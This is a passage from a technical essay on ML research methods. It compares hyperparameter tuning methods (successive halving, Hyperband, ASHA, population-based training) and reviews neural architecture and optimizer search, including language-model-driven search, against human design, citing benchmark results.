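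Newer samplers also make use of wrong guesses. Zoltowski, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Parallelizing MCMC Across the Sequence Length*, guess the entire chain, check every step at the same time, and use the mismatches to correct the whole chain at once. They computed 100,000 samples in 147 rounds of correction in one example, far more than a tree of accept-or-reject decisions could cover. Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models*, showed that such methods can calculate T steps in a time that grows only as (log T)² if small errors die out as the process continues. If errors grow, as they do in chaotic systems, the corrections take too long to be useful.

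These methods rely on formulas for how each step changes when the previous one changes, and a lab has no such formula for its experiments. Still, a wrong guess may be close enough to be worth correcting. If the final architecture differs only slightly from the one the lab tuned in advance, the old learning rate may need only a small adjustment.

The calculations above treat the guesses as independent, but a lab's guesses can share a flaw, like the ten fixes that rested on one diagnosis. Suppose every guess is right if one assumption is true and wrong if it is false, and the assumption has a 70% chance of being true. The whole path is then as likely to be right as any single guess, so six speculative experiments on one path yield 4.2 useful ones on average, instead of 2.06. The tree that was best for independent guesses yields only 3.1, because it uses one experiment on a combination of right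 and wrong guesses that can't happen.

The single path is also riskier, since all six speculative experiments are useless 30% of the time. Backup branches may not help much if the lab needs many at once. The simulations in *Multipath Execution* accounted for the same problem in processors, where a cluster of wrong predictions can use up all the spare paths.

Pankratov and Alistarh's proof that the likeliest branches are the best choice doesn't require the guesses to be independent, but the probabilities must be right. A lab needs a backup branch only when an earlier guess was wrong, so for each one it has to consider what else it would probably have got wrong. If the first guess fails because the learning rate matters more than anyone thought, the next experiment on the backup branch shouldn't assume the old view of the learning rate.

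## Moving compute between trials during training: successive halving and population-based training

The calculations so far left out what a lab can learn from an experiment before it ends. Researchers can test a model at any checkpoint during training, and a run that is far behind the others after an hour often has little chance of finishing best. If the lab stops such runs and gives their chips to better ones, it can try many more settings for the same money.

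### Successive halving

*Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (Jamieson and Talwalkar, 2015) applied this idea to hyperparameters, using an algorithm from bandit theory. In successive halving, the lab gives every trial the same small amount of training, drops the worse half, trains the rest for longer, and repeats until one trial remains. It can also drop a different share at each stage.

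Suppose a lab has 81 random combinations of settings and keeps the best third at each stage. A full run takes 81 epochs (passes through the training data).

| Stage | Trials | Epochs completed by each trial | Epochs of new training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 54 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 54 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 54 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 54 |

The search takes 297 epochs of training, compared with 6,561 for running all 81 trials to the end. If results follow a bell curve, the best of four random full runs is on average 1.0 standard deviations better than a typical run, and the best of 81 is 2.4 better. Successive halving finds the best of the 81 with less training than four full runs take, provided that the early rankings are right.

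With 81 machines, the five stages must run in sequence, but together they take only as long as one full run, because the winner trains for 81 epochs without a break. An ordinary sweep on 81 machines would take just as long and use all of them throughout. Successive halving frees 54 of them after the first epoch.

The lab risks dropping a slow starter, a trial that begins badly but would have finished well. A lab that kept only the best third of the eleven *ArchSpace* runs just before the final learning-rate decay would have dropped the eventual winner.

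### Hyperband

How early a lab can safely drop trials depends on how far a trial's current loss may be from its final loss. *Hyperband* (Lisha Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) assumes that this margin shrinks as training continues. Once the margin is less than half the gap between two trials' final losses, the trial with the lower current loss will also finish with the lower loss. Trials that converge slowly or end close together therefore need more training before the lab can choose between them.

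Nobody knows these margins in advance, so Hyperband runs successive halving several times, each time starting with fewer, longer trials. If a full run takes 81 epochs, the first search starts with 81 trials of one epoch each, the second with 27 trials of three epochs, the third with nine trials of nine epochs, and the fourth with six trials of 27 epochs. The fifth consists of five full runs, which is ordinary random search. Hyperband takes up to five times as much compute as a single search, but protects against dropping trials much too early.

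In a test on handwritten digits, starting with 27 trials worked best, and Hyperband did nearly as well without being given that number. On three harder sets of images, Hyperband was more than 20 times faster than random search. But on two of those sets, repeating only the version that dropped trials fastest beat everything else, Hyperband included. On the third, a form of Bayesian optimisation that also stopped weak trials early did better than Hyperband.

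### Removing the wait for the slowest trial

In ordinary successive halving, every trial in a stage must finish before any can move on, so one slow or crashed trial can hold up all the others. The survey *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) points out that machines whose trials have finished sit idle in the meantime.

*A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning* (Liam Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2018) introduced ASHA, an asynchronous version that removes this wait. Whenever a machine becomes free, the program looks for a trial that ranks in the top third of those that have finished the same stage so far, and moves it to the next stage. If it finds none, it starts a new trial in the first stage. Once three trials have finished the first stage, the best of them can continue, even though a later one may turn out to be better.

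Each early promotion is speculative, and some are wrong. The number of wrong promotions in the first stage grows roughly with the square root of the number of trials. For 10,000 trials, that would be about 100, or 1% of the trials.

Liam Li and colleagues first ran ASHA on 25 machines, tuning networks that classify small images. On one task, a single machine took about 700 minutes to get the error below 23%, while 25 machines took less than 25 minutes, close to the ideal speed-up. Training times on this task varied widely (mean 30 minutes, standard deviation 27), so the version that waited for every trial did much worse. On an easier task, a few hundred trials were enough to find good settings, so the extra machines helped less and the speed-up was only about tenfold.

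The largest test used 500 machines to tune an older type of language model. ASHA found good settings in about the time needed to train one model fully. It reached a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) below 80 about three times as fast as Vizier, Google's internal tuning service. Vizier ran without its own rule for stopping weak trials, which had a bug at the time, so early stopping in general probably explains part of the difference. ASHA's best model reached a perplexity of 76.6, while the originally published result for the largest model in the search was 78.4.

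### Trials that share their early training

Some trials differ only in what happens late in training. Suppose four trials use the same settings for the first 60 epochs and then four different learning rates for the last 40. Run separately, they take 400 epochs. If the lab runs the shared part once, saves a checkpoint and starts the last 40 epochs of each trial from it, they take 60 + 4 × 40 = 220.

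*Hippo* (2020) describes a system that does this automatically. It splits each trial into stages, merges the stages that trials share into a tree, and runs each merged stage once. In tests on several models, it used fewer GPU-hours and finished sooner than Ray Tune, a widely used tuning program. If every trial had its own machine, sharing would save compute but not time, because the first 60 epochs would still have to finish before any ending could start.

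Sharing also narrows the comparison. All four endings start from the same weights, so any luck in the first 60 epochs affects them all equally. That makes it easier to see which ending is best from this checkpoint, but a different ending might be best from another checkpoint.

### Population-based training

Successive halving keeps each trial's settings fixed while it runs, but many settings work better if they change during training. If training has ten phases and the learning rate can take three values in each, there are 3^10 = 59,049 possible schedules, compared with only three fixed values. A lab could tune one phase at a time by trying three values side by side in full runs, but the ten rounds would take ten times as long as a single run.

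Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, found a way to search for a schedule during a single run. Their method trains a population of models at the same time, each with its own weights and settings, and repeats four steps:

1. Train every member for a while with its current settings.
2. Measure every member's score on data held back from training.
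3. Replace a weak member with a copy of a strong one, including its weights and settings.
4. Change the copied settings slightly, for instance by multiplying each by 0.8 or 1.2, and continue training.

In one version, a member in the bottom 20% copies a random member from the top 20%. Each member can compare its score with the latest scores of the others, so they don't all have to stop at the same moment.

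Here is an invented example with four members and one setting, the learning rate. After each cycle, the worst member copies the best, then multiplies the copied learning rate by 0.8.

| Member | Rate in cycle 1 | Score | Rate in cycle 2 | Score | Rate in cycle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.010 | 52 | 0.010 | 58 | 0.010 |
| B | 0.005 | 48 | 0.005 | 57 | 0.005 |
| C | 0.002 | 41 | 0.002 | 50 | 0.0064 (copy of D) |
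| D | 0.001 | 33 | 0.008 (copy of A) | 61 | 0.008 |

After the first cycle, D replaces its weights with A's and continues at a slightly lower learning rate. This puts D in the lead after the second cycle, so C copies D's weights and lowers the rate again. C's weights have now trained at 0.010 and then 0.008, and will continue at 0.0064, a decreasing schedule that nobody specified in advance.

The comparisons still happen in sequence, but the population doesn't restart training after each one. Ten decisions about the learning rate can therefore fit into about the time of one full run, whereas tuning phase by phase would take ten full runs. The method requires a full run's worth of chips for every member, and it selects settings by their scores at the next comparison, long before their effect on the finished model is known.

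### Results in games, translation and images

Jaderberg and colleagues tested the method mostly on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. They compared it with random search using the same number of members for the games, and with carefully tuned settings for translation and image generation.

| Task | Members | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
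| 3D mazes and similar games | 40 | Percent of human score | 93 | 106 |
| Four Atari games | 80 | Percent of human score | 147 | 181 |
| StarCraft II exercises | 30 | Percent of human score | 36 | 39 |
| English–German translation | 32 | BLEU, a measure of translation quality | 22.30 | 22.65 |
| Image generation | 45 | Inception score, a measure of image quality | 6.45 | 6.89 |

The gain in translation was small, but the baseline schedule had been tuned extensively by hand and with Bayesian optimisation. Population-based training found a similar schedule automatically, with a learning rate that started low, jumped and then decayed.

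In the 3D games, copying only weights or only settings helped less than copying both. Training new models with the population's final settings also gave worse results than the full method, so the benefit didn't come only from finding one good set of values.

Two of the inventors of population-based training, Jaderberg and Oriol Vinyals, led teams that used it in 2019. Jaderberg's system reached human level in a capture-the-flag version of Quake III, and Vinyals's reached grandmaster level in StarCraft II. Both systems depended on much more than their tuning method, so they show that population-based training works at a large scale but not how much it contributed.

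### Language models in 2026

Researchers were slow to apply the method to the post-training of language models. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, tested it on reinforcement learning with tasks a program can check, such as puzzles, mathematics and errands in simulated phone apps. They compared a population of eight models with eight independent runs. Each model had four billion weights and trained for 66 hours on four Nvidia B200 chips.

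The table gives the percentage of test tasks solved near the end of training. The "chosen model" is the one with the highest score on separate validation tasks.

| Tasks | Average, independent | Average, population | Chosen model, independent | Chosen model, population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, tuned start | 75.4 | 77.6 | 78.0 | 78.1 |
| Puzzles, poor start | 40.9 | 76.4 | 45.9 | 76.7 |
| Mathematics, science and code | 49.3 | 60.6 | 56.8 | 62.0 |
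| App errands, normal | 77.0 | 84.7 | 78.5 | 86.9 |
| App errands, hard | 56.8 | 63.2 | 68.4 | 64.2 |

The population has the better average in every case, partly because it replaces failed runs with copies of good ones. The last two columns matter more to a lab that needs only one model. In those columns, the population's gain almost disappears on the puzzles with a tuned start, and the independent runs produced the better model on the hard errands.

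The runs that started from poor settings are the most relevant to saving time. Xu and colleagues had found the tuned settings by hand over a series of trial runs. From deliberately worse settings, the independent runs improved for a while and then collapsed, but the population recovered. Its average of 76.4% was slightly higher than the 75.4% that independent runs reached from the tuned settings. On this task, one population run therefore replaced most of a sequence of tuning runs, though its chosen model was 1.3 points behind the best-tuned independent one.

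In the puzzle run with a tuned start, the eight models tried 205 combinations of settings, or about 26 each. Doubling the population to 16 doubled the compute and raised the population's best test score from 79.4% to 81.0%.

Xu and colleagues also took the typical settings from the end of the run on mathematics, science and code and used them to train eight new models independently. These did better than the original independent runs but not as well as the population, which agrees with what Jaderberg and colleagues had found in games. A lab can keep the trained model, but it can't count on matching its quality by training a new one with the final settings.

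### Settings that help now and hurt later

Population-based training is greedy, meaning it picks whatever looks best at the next comparison. This is a problem when it sets the learning rate, for example. Lowering the rate usually improves the score quickly, because smaller steps let the weights settle, but a model that settles too early may never find a better solution. Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021) noted in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* that good hand-made schedules often keep the rate high for a large part of training. A population tends to lower it sooner, because members that keep a high rate look worse and get replaced.

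*Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues, 2025) measured the damage by training simulated robots to move. It gave each method 32 members and compared the scores early in training and much later. Ordinary population-based training compared its members' scores every million steps.

| Robot | Random search, 50 million steps | Population, 50 million | Random search, 1 billion | Population, 1 billion | Several frequencies, 1 billion |
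|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 3,309 | 3,822 | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

On Walker2D, the ordinary population was ahead at 50 million steps but hardly improved after that, and its final score was little more than half that of random search. By a billion steps, the ordinary population had fallen behind on four of the five robots. In one humanoid run, progress stopped after 340 million steps. The humanoid is prone to this because it can get stuck in habits, such as running on one leg, that are hard to abandon without scoring worse for a while.

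Copying also makes the members more alike. Doulazmi and colleagues checked this by giving every member the same fixed settings and copying only weights. The population still fell behind independent runs in some cases, and poor choices of settings during training could not explain the gap because the settings never changed.

Their remedy, shown in the last column, splits the population into four groups of eight, which compare scores every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps respectively. A member of a faster group can copy both the weights and the settings of a better-scoring member of a slower group. Slower groups copy only the weights from faster ones, so a learning rate that has fallen too early doesn't spread. This version had the highest score on all five robots.

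Several variants of population-based training choose new settings with Bayesian optimisation instead of random changes, but this doesn't solve the problem. In *To be greedy, or not to be*, Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025) showed that these variants are guaranteed only to approach the greedy schedule, which may not be the best one. They also found that no variant was best both when short-term gains help in the long run and when they hurt.

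A simpler remedy is to compare less often, but the right interval depends on the task. In further tests, the humanoid did best with comparisons every 10% or 33% of the training budget, and Hopper with every 1% or 3%. In *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (2025), Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman proposed starting at 1% and, each time progress stalls, doubling the interval and restarting. At each restart, half the members get new random weights, and the others get a shrunken copy of the good weights with some noise added. This gives them a chance to leave a bad solution without losing everything they have learned.

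On eight image recognition and robot control tasks, with a population of eight, this method clearly beat five older variants with untuned intervals. It still beat four of them when each had four full runs with different intervals, using four times the compute. The fifth then scored slightly higher, but the difference was within the noise.

### Small populations and slow starters

Jaderberg and colleagues got less reliable results with populations of ten or fewer than with populations of 20 to 40, which gave consistent gains. Few labs can afford 40 copies of an expensive run. Dalibard and Jaderberg proposed splitting the population into separate groups that favour fast improvement over high scores, but this was the weakest of the five older variants in the tests with eight members, probably because the groups were too small.

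Xu and colleagues made population-based training work with eight models by replacing them less often. A model copies another only if it is in the bottom quarter and trails the best model by more than both the standard deviation of the scores and 5% of the best model's score. If the gap is smaller, the model may get new settings but keeps its own weights. The program also discards fewer models because of one unlucky evaluation.

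Trials that improve slowly at first remain a problem for every method that judges trials early. The tests with eight members also included SMAC3, which combines Bayesian optimisation with early stopping. It did no better than random search overall, probably because it used much of its compute on short trials. That strategy worked on Hopper, where early results predicted final results well, but not on the humanoid. The restart method also beat ASHA, but these tests gave each method only enough compute for eight full runs, and ASHA is meant for searches that try far more settings than there are machines.

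### Moving a schedule to a larger model

Population-based training multiplies the compute a run needs by the size of the population. A population of eight would have occupied 8,192 H100s instead of 1,024 for the 47 days of pretraining and its extensions in *Olmo 3*. Finding a schedule with small models takes less compute, but that schedule may not suit the large model, because the best settings often change with size and, as the *ArchSpace* runs showed, results from small models don't always predict them well.

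A schedule found by population-based training is riskier to reuse than a single learning rate, because each change in it suited the weights the members had at that moment. A lab would probably have to check the schedule in a few runs at the larger size, which adds back one of the rounds the population had saved.

Population-based training also needs members that can use one another's weights. If two models have different numbers or sizes of layers, one can't simply continue from a copy of the other. One variant instead trains the new model to imitate the old one, but this takes extra training, and the imitation has to suit the task. ASHA never copies weights between trials, so it can compare different architectures without this step.

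## Architecture search with thousands of parallel trials, compared with human design

Neural architecture search is probably the largest public test of whether thousands of parallel trials can replace a sequence of human ideas. A program generates network designs, trains them and uses the scores to choose more designs. Human designers usually change a few things at a time and try to understand each result before going on. Both methods produce architectures, so we can compare their results directly and see which designs later researchers adopted.

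### How a search works

A search space is the set of designs the program can propose. A search strategy is its rule for choosing among them, and an evaluation method is how it scores each one.

The field became popular after Zoph and Le published *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They searched for image networks built from convolutions, which are layers that slide small filters across an image. For each layer, the program chose one of four filter heights, one of four filter widths, and one of four numbers of filters. That makes 64 options per layer, so 15 layers allow 64^15, or about 10^27, different networks, without counting the choice of which layers to connect.

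A small neural network called the controller generated these choices one after another. The system trained the resulting network for 50 epochs on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and measured its accuracy on 5,000 images held back from training. Reinforcement learning made the choices in high-scoring networks more likely next time.

The search needed many trials because each one gave little information. Each score measured a whole network, so the controller had to average over many networks to learn which of its dozens of choices helped. Each trial also took a lot of computation, since every network started training from new random weights.

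The system trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time, on 800 GPUs for about four weeks. That is 22,400 GPU-days, or 61 years on a single GPU. Some later papers mistakenly report this figure as GPU-hours. Each GPU trained about 16 networks in succession, so even this broad search took roughly 16 sequential rounds.

### The record up to 2021

The next searches used a smaller space. In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017), the controller designed only two small building blocks, called cells, which people stacked many times to make the full network, NASNet. The program could test cells in small networks on CIFAR-10, and people could reuse the best ones in large networks for ImageNet, a much harder set of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

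In *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (2018), Real, Aggarwal and colleagues replaced the controller with evolution and called the result AmoebaNet. Their program kept a population of 100 trained networks. It repeatedly drew 25 at random, copied the design of the best one with a small random change, trained the copy, added it to the population and removed the oldest member. Removing the oldest network instead of the worst kept the population from settling too early on one lucky design.

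| Search | Machines | Time | Networks trained | Searched design | Best human design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First search, 2016 | 800 GPUs | 28 days | 12,800 | 3.65% error, CIFAR-10 | 3.46% |
| NASNet, 2017 | 500 GPUs | 4 days | 20,000 | 2.40% error, CIFAR-10 | 2.56% |
| AmoebaNet, 2018 | 450 GPUs | 7 days | 20,000 | 82.8% accuracy, ImageNet | 82.7% |

The first search came close to matching the best human design, but only after people added 40 filters to every layer of the winning network, which cut its error from 4.47% to 3.65%. NASNet matched the best human-designed network on ImageNet, at 82.7% accuracy, while using 44% less computation per image. AmoebaNet later reached 83.9% when researchers made it as large as the available memory allowed.

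In 2019 Google used evolutionary search to design a translation model, the Evolved Transformer. *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021) puts the cost of that search at up to $150,000, on 200 of Google's TPU chips. At a small model size, the Evolved Transformer beat the ordinary Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, by 0.7 BLEU points.

*Primer* (So, Mańke et al., 2021), the most useful of these early searches for language models, used evolution to rewrite the Transformer's program from basic operations such as addition, logarithms and matrix multiplication. The search scored each design on how well it predicted text after 24 hours of training on one chip. To save compute, it stopped weak designs early and used seven hours of training as a stand-in for the full 24. This reduced the average test to 1.1 hours, so about 25,000 designs took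 roughly 27,500 chip-hours instead of 600,000.

At 500 million weights, Primer reached the quality of Google's original T5 architecture with 4.2 times less compute. At 1.9 billion weights, it needed a third as much compute as a comparable Transformer. These gains are much larger than those in the image searches, although the original T5 lacked some improvements that people had already found.

David So and colleagues traced most of the gain to two small changes. One squares the output of ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The other adds a narrow convolution inside attention, the part of the network that looks up information from earlier tokens. The convolution mixes each token's vectors with those of its immediate neighbours.

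The search replaced many rounds of trial and error, but people still had to test carefully afterwards to separate these changes from the others that evolution produced. One of Primer's other changes multiplied some values by −1.12 and had no effect. Another made attention share weights and generally hurt performance, and a third worked only on text of a fixed length.

### Sharing weights between designs

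Few laboratories could devote thousands of GPU-days to a search, so researchers looked for ways to avoid training every design from scratch. The most popular was weight sharing, in which the program builds one large network that contains every option at every position. A candidate design is one route through this network and uses the weights already on that route. Training the large network takes about as much computation as training one ordinary network, and the program can then score thousands of candidates with very little more.

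According to *NSGA-Net* (2018), a weight-sharing method called ENAS finished its search in less than 16 hours on one GPU. Another, DARTS, took 1.5 to 4 days. DARTS mixes all the options at each position and gradually adjusts the proportions the same way it adjusts weights, so it needs no separate controller. By 2019, a related method in *Searching for A Robust Neural Architecture in Four GPU Hours* had found a network with 2.82% error on CIFAR-10 in under four hours on one GPU.

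Weight sharing changes the comparison with human design because it removed most of the separate trials that early searches ran in parallel to save time. For a lab with only a few GPUs, it probably saved far more calendar time than extra parallel runs could have.

Sharing weights made the scores less reliable. The shared weights have to serve many designs at once, so they suit none of them exactly, and a design that does well with them may not do well with its own. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) estimates that such shortcuts reduce computation by a factor of ten to a thousand but rank designs less accurately.

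The results were also hard to check. Li and Talwalkar looked at 12 papers on new search methods from major conferences in 2018 and 2019 and found that none was exactly reproducible. Some had no public search code, and none supplied the random seeds. Most also reported only the best network, probably from a single search, which is weak evidence of how well the method usually works.

### Random designs from the same space

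A network found by architecture search may be good because the program chose well, or because nearly every network in the search space is good. Researchers can tell which by training randomly chosen designs from the same space in the same way.

The early searches did better than random search. Zoph and colleagues found that after 20 epochs of training, their controller's best network was more than one percentage point better than the best from random search with the same number of trials. Real and colleagues ran evolution, reinforcement learning and random search five times each, and random search came last. Evolution and reinforcement learning reached similar final accuracy, but evolution improved faster at first and found networks that needed less computation.

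Li and Talwalkar objected that such comparisons put random search at a disadvantage by training every random design in full. When they used ASHA to stop weak random designs early, the best one had an error of 2.85% on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.89% in the published ENAS result. On a small language task, perplexity was 56.4 for random search and 56.3 for ENAS. DARTS was still better than this baseline, but by much less than earlier papers had suggested. Random search with shared weights beat the published results on the language task.

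*NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (Yang, Esperança and Carlucci, 2019) tested eight search methods on five image datasets. For each method and dataset, it compared eight designs found by the search with eight random ones. The searched designs were worse on average in 13 of the 40 comparisons. Only one method was better than random on all five datasets, by between 0.2% and 1.2%.

Yang and colleagues fully trained 214 random designs from the space used by DARTS. The worst reached 96.18% accuracy and the best 97.56%, a difference small enough for luck to have a large influence on the ranking. When they trained 32 designs twice with different random seeds, only about 74% of pairs kept their order. When they made the networks deeper, as researchers often do after a search, about 77% of pairs kept their order, and some designs moved by as many as 18 places.

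Changes to the training recipe helped much more than architecture search did. Training longer, using more filters and adding several standard tricks improved random designs by more than three percentage points. The largest improvement from any search method on the same images was 0.69 points.

*Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) was too harsh on the field as a whole when it concluded that architecture search "by and large does not work". The larger searches beat random search at equal numbers of trials, and Primer's improvements carried over to other programs and data. The conclusion is fairer for the many later searches that used little compute, in which researchers often compared a searched network trained with a new recipe to older networks trained without it.

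### How much people had already decided

Before a search begins, people decide which designs it can reach. In NASNet, they fixed the overall layout, chose how many times to repeat each cell, and supplied a list of operations already common in human designs. They also trained the final networks with cutout, a human invention that hides a random patch of each training image. Cutout lowered the largest NASNet's error from 2.97% to 2.40%. That improvement is more than three times the 0.16-point gap between NASNet and the best human design, which also used cutout.

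Human designers had discovered that deep networks train better with skip connections, which carry information past one or more layers. In the first search, Zoph and Le let their controller decide where to put them. One of the resulting networks had an error of 5.50%. Its error was 5.56% with skip connections between all its layers and 7.97% without any. Skip connections therefore lowered this network's error by about 2.5 percentage points, of which only 0.06 came from the search's choice of where to put them.

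Yang and colleagues tested how much the operations mattered by replacing the usual list with a deliberately worse one. The average accuracy of random designs fell by only 0.18 points. The way people had arranged the cells seemed to matter much more than the operations the program chose.

A more open space reduces this bias but makes the search harder. In Primer's space, 78% of random programs as long as the Transformer broke down within five minutes of training. Primer started evolution from copies of the Transformer because starting from random programs made no progress in small tests. This kept the human design as the starting point, although it was no longer built into the rules of the search.

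Human designs also improved with newer training recipes. In 2022, researchers at Meta took ResNet-50, an image network from 2015, and trained it with the methods that had become usual for newer designs. Its accuracy on ImageNet rose from 76.1% to 78.8% before they changed the network itself. They then modernised the design step by step, measuring each change, and reached about 82% with a network they called ConvNeXt.

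ConvNeXt came within a point of NASNet's 82.7% accuracy with about a fifth of the computation per image. This shows that an old human design had room for improvement that older comparisons with searched networks hadn't revealed. It doesn't prove that people are better at design than a search, because ConvNeXt drew on five more years of research.

### Optimizers found by search and by hand

An optimizer is the rule that updates a model's weights after each batch, using gradients, which show how the loss would change with each weight. The standard optimizer, Adam, keeps two running averages for every weight. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023) describes a search through short programs for a better optimizer. The search produced Lion, which uses less memory because it keeps only one running average per weight. Lion combines that average with the current gradient, keeps only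 the sign of the result, and moves every weight up or down by the same amount.

Lion did about as well as Adam or better on language models, and Google used it in the system that predicts clicks on search advertisements. Its advantage grew with the batch size, but in some settings the advantage was small or not statistically significant. As with Primer, people did part of the work. The search used small tasks, so they had to simplify the winning programs and select those that still worked on large tasks.

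*Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) reports that a second evolutionary search arrived at a similar rule, which also updates weights by sign but keeps parts of Adam. This is some evidence that the idea is good and easy for a search to find. But the search used training runs of only 500 steps, and the settings it selected react quickly to recent gradients, which may suit short runs better than long ones.

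Human researchers designed Muon, the most successful new optimizer for large language models. Keller Jordan and others introduced it in 2024. Adam and Lion treat each weight separately, but Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix and rebalances each update so that a few directions don't dominate it. Muon builds on Shampoo, a human-designed optimizer from 2018 that also used the matrix structure.

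The Chinese company Moonshot AI found that Muon needed about half as much compute as Adam to reach the same loss, and used a modified version to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights. The search that found Lion and the people who developed Muon did not work with the same budget and test, so comparing their results doesn't show which method is better. Still, the search found a simpler rule of a familiar kind, while the people found a better way to use the network's structure.

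### Language models as designers

Older searches made random changes or learned from scores alone. A language model can base its changes on the existing code and published research. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, combines this ability with evolutionary search. The language model rewrites a program, an automatic test scores the result, and the system includes the best programs and their scores in later prompts. *ArchAgent* (2026) applies AlphaEvolve to chip design, using it to write rules for what a processor should keep in its fast memory and testing them in a simulator.

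AlphaEvolve works best when its solutions can be tested quickly and exactly. Google reported that AlphaEvolve sped up an important calculation in the training of its Gemini models by 23%, which cut their training time by about 1%. The saving is useful, but it comes from running an existing architecture faster, without changing it.

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu et al., 2025) describes the largest published test on architectures, in which a system called ASI-Arch searched for linear attention designs. In ordinary attention, the model compares each token with all earlier ones, so computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention keeps a fixed-size memory instead, so computation grows in proportion to the length. The search started from DeltaNet, a human design that corrects its memory when a stored value turns out to be wrong.

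The search worked like a funnel:

| Stage | Designs trained | Weights | Tokens per design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 1,773 | 20 million | 1 billion |
| Verification | about 150 | 340 million | 1 billion |
| Final test | 5 | 1.3 billion | 15 billion |

The whole project took about 20,000 GPU-hours, or 833 GPU-days, which is less than 4% of the GPU time in the first search of 2016. Several programs worked in parallel from a shared list of the 50 best designs. The list stayed fixed for the first 200 trials and then changed after every 50 trials, so the search had a serial depth of about 32 rounds.

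At 340 million weights, 105 designs beat the human baselines. In the final test of five designs, the best scored 0.97 points higher than DeltaNet on average over 14 benchmarks, and the other four scored between 0.07 and 0.75 points higher. Mamba2, a strong human design, scored 0.34 points higher than DeltaNet.

The paper's original title compared the work to AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, and many readers thought the comparison absurd. The published numbers are also a reason for caution, because all five finalists trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and used 42% to 99% more memory. Every design trained on the same number of tokens, so the slower ones used more machine time.

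The gains are also small compared with the noise. Gated DeltaNet, a human-designed improvement on DeltaNet, averaged 0.94 points higher than the original at 340 million weights but 0.58 points lower at 1.3 billion. Most of that deficit came from a single benchmark, on which it scored 6.6 points lower. One benchmark can therefore move the average by almost half a point, so a lead of 0.97 points needs repeated runs to be convincing.

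Xu and colleagues emphasise that the number of successful designs grew almost in proportion to the number of trials. That would happen in any search where each new trial has a steady chance of beating a fixed baseline, whether or not the best design keeps improving at the same rate. In one of their shorter reruns, the best score didn't change between the 20th and the 100th trial.

*ASI-Evolve* (2026) describes a later system for the same task and reports the same 105 designs and 0.97-point gain, so it isn't an independent check.

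Most of the ideas in ASI-Arch were familiar. Xu and colleagues had a language model classify the parts of each design by origin, and it attributed about 52% to human papers, 38% to lessons from earlier trials and 10% to original ideas. In the 105 best designs, it classified only 6.6% as original. These designs mostly added gates and convolutions, which were already common in linear attention.

Other search systems also tend to stay close to known ideas. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026) warns that language models often propose a narrow set of patterns from their training data, so its method uses an ordinary algorithm to choose the direction of the search. In *Auto-Research Arena* (2026), six language-model methods and a standard Bayesian optimiser worked on nine goals, such as using less memory or less data. They produced 32 findings, many of which matched directions that researchers were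 already pursuing.

A language model can also change the search space, which was fixed in older search programs. In *Large Discovery Models* (2026), progress on a small training program levelled off and resumed only after the language model added new settings to search over. More trials in the old space would probably have improved the results little.

Nvidia's Jet-Nemotron models, released in 2025, combined human design with automated search. The designers started from a trained language model and kept many of its weights, so they didn't have to train each candidate from scratch. They used an automated search to choose which layers should keep full attention and to tune some of the architecture's sizes for speed. They designed the new linear attention block that replaced full attention in the other layers themselves.

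### What reached the leading open models

Open-weight models are useful for this comparison because their makers publish the architecture. Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, three of the leading open models of 2024 and 2025, all use versions of the Transformer, which people designed. People also designed the methods these models use to encode each token's position and control the size of internal values, as well as the mixture-of-experts layers that DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 use to activate only part of the network for each token.

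All three models have one small part linked to automated search, a function called Swish that their layers use in combination with a gate. Researchers at Google picked out Swish with a search in 2017, but others had proposed it a year earlier, so the search only drew attention to it. People added the gate later.

Primer's squared ReLU has a better claim to being a new and useful discovery. Nvidia used it in several of its Nemotron models. David So and colleagues knew of no earlier work showing that such a function helped in Transformers, though they noted that mathematicians had studied functions of this kind before.

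Some large open models also use linear attention. Alibaba used Gated DeltaNet in Qwen3-Next, and Moonshot AI developed its own version, Kimi Delta Attention. Both are human designs with short convolutions much like Primer's, though researchers had other reasons to add these and may not have taken them from Primer's search.

Searches have had more influence on settings, such as learning rates and batch sizes, than on designs, but settings don't appear in a list of a model's parts.

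### Whether the missing designs needed a sequence of ideas

On this evidence, broad parallel search is good at finding small changes that each improve a known design independently. Primer's two main changes are typical in that each works without the other. A lab that had thought of both could have tested them in the same round. Evolutionary search was valuable because nobody had thought to test them.

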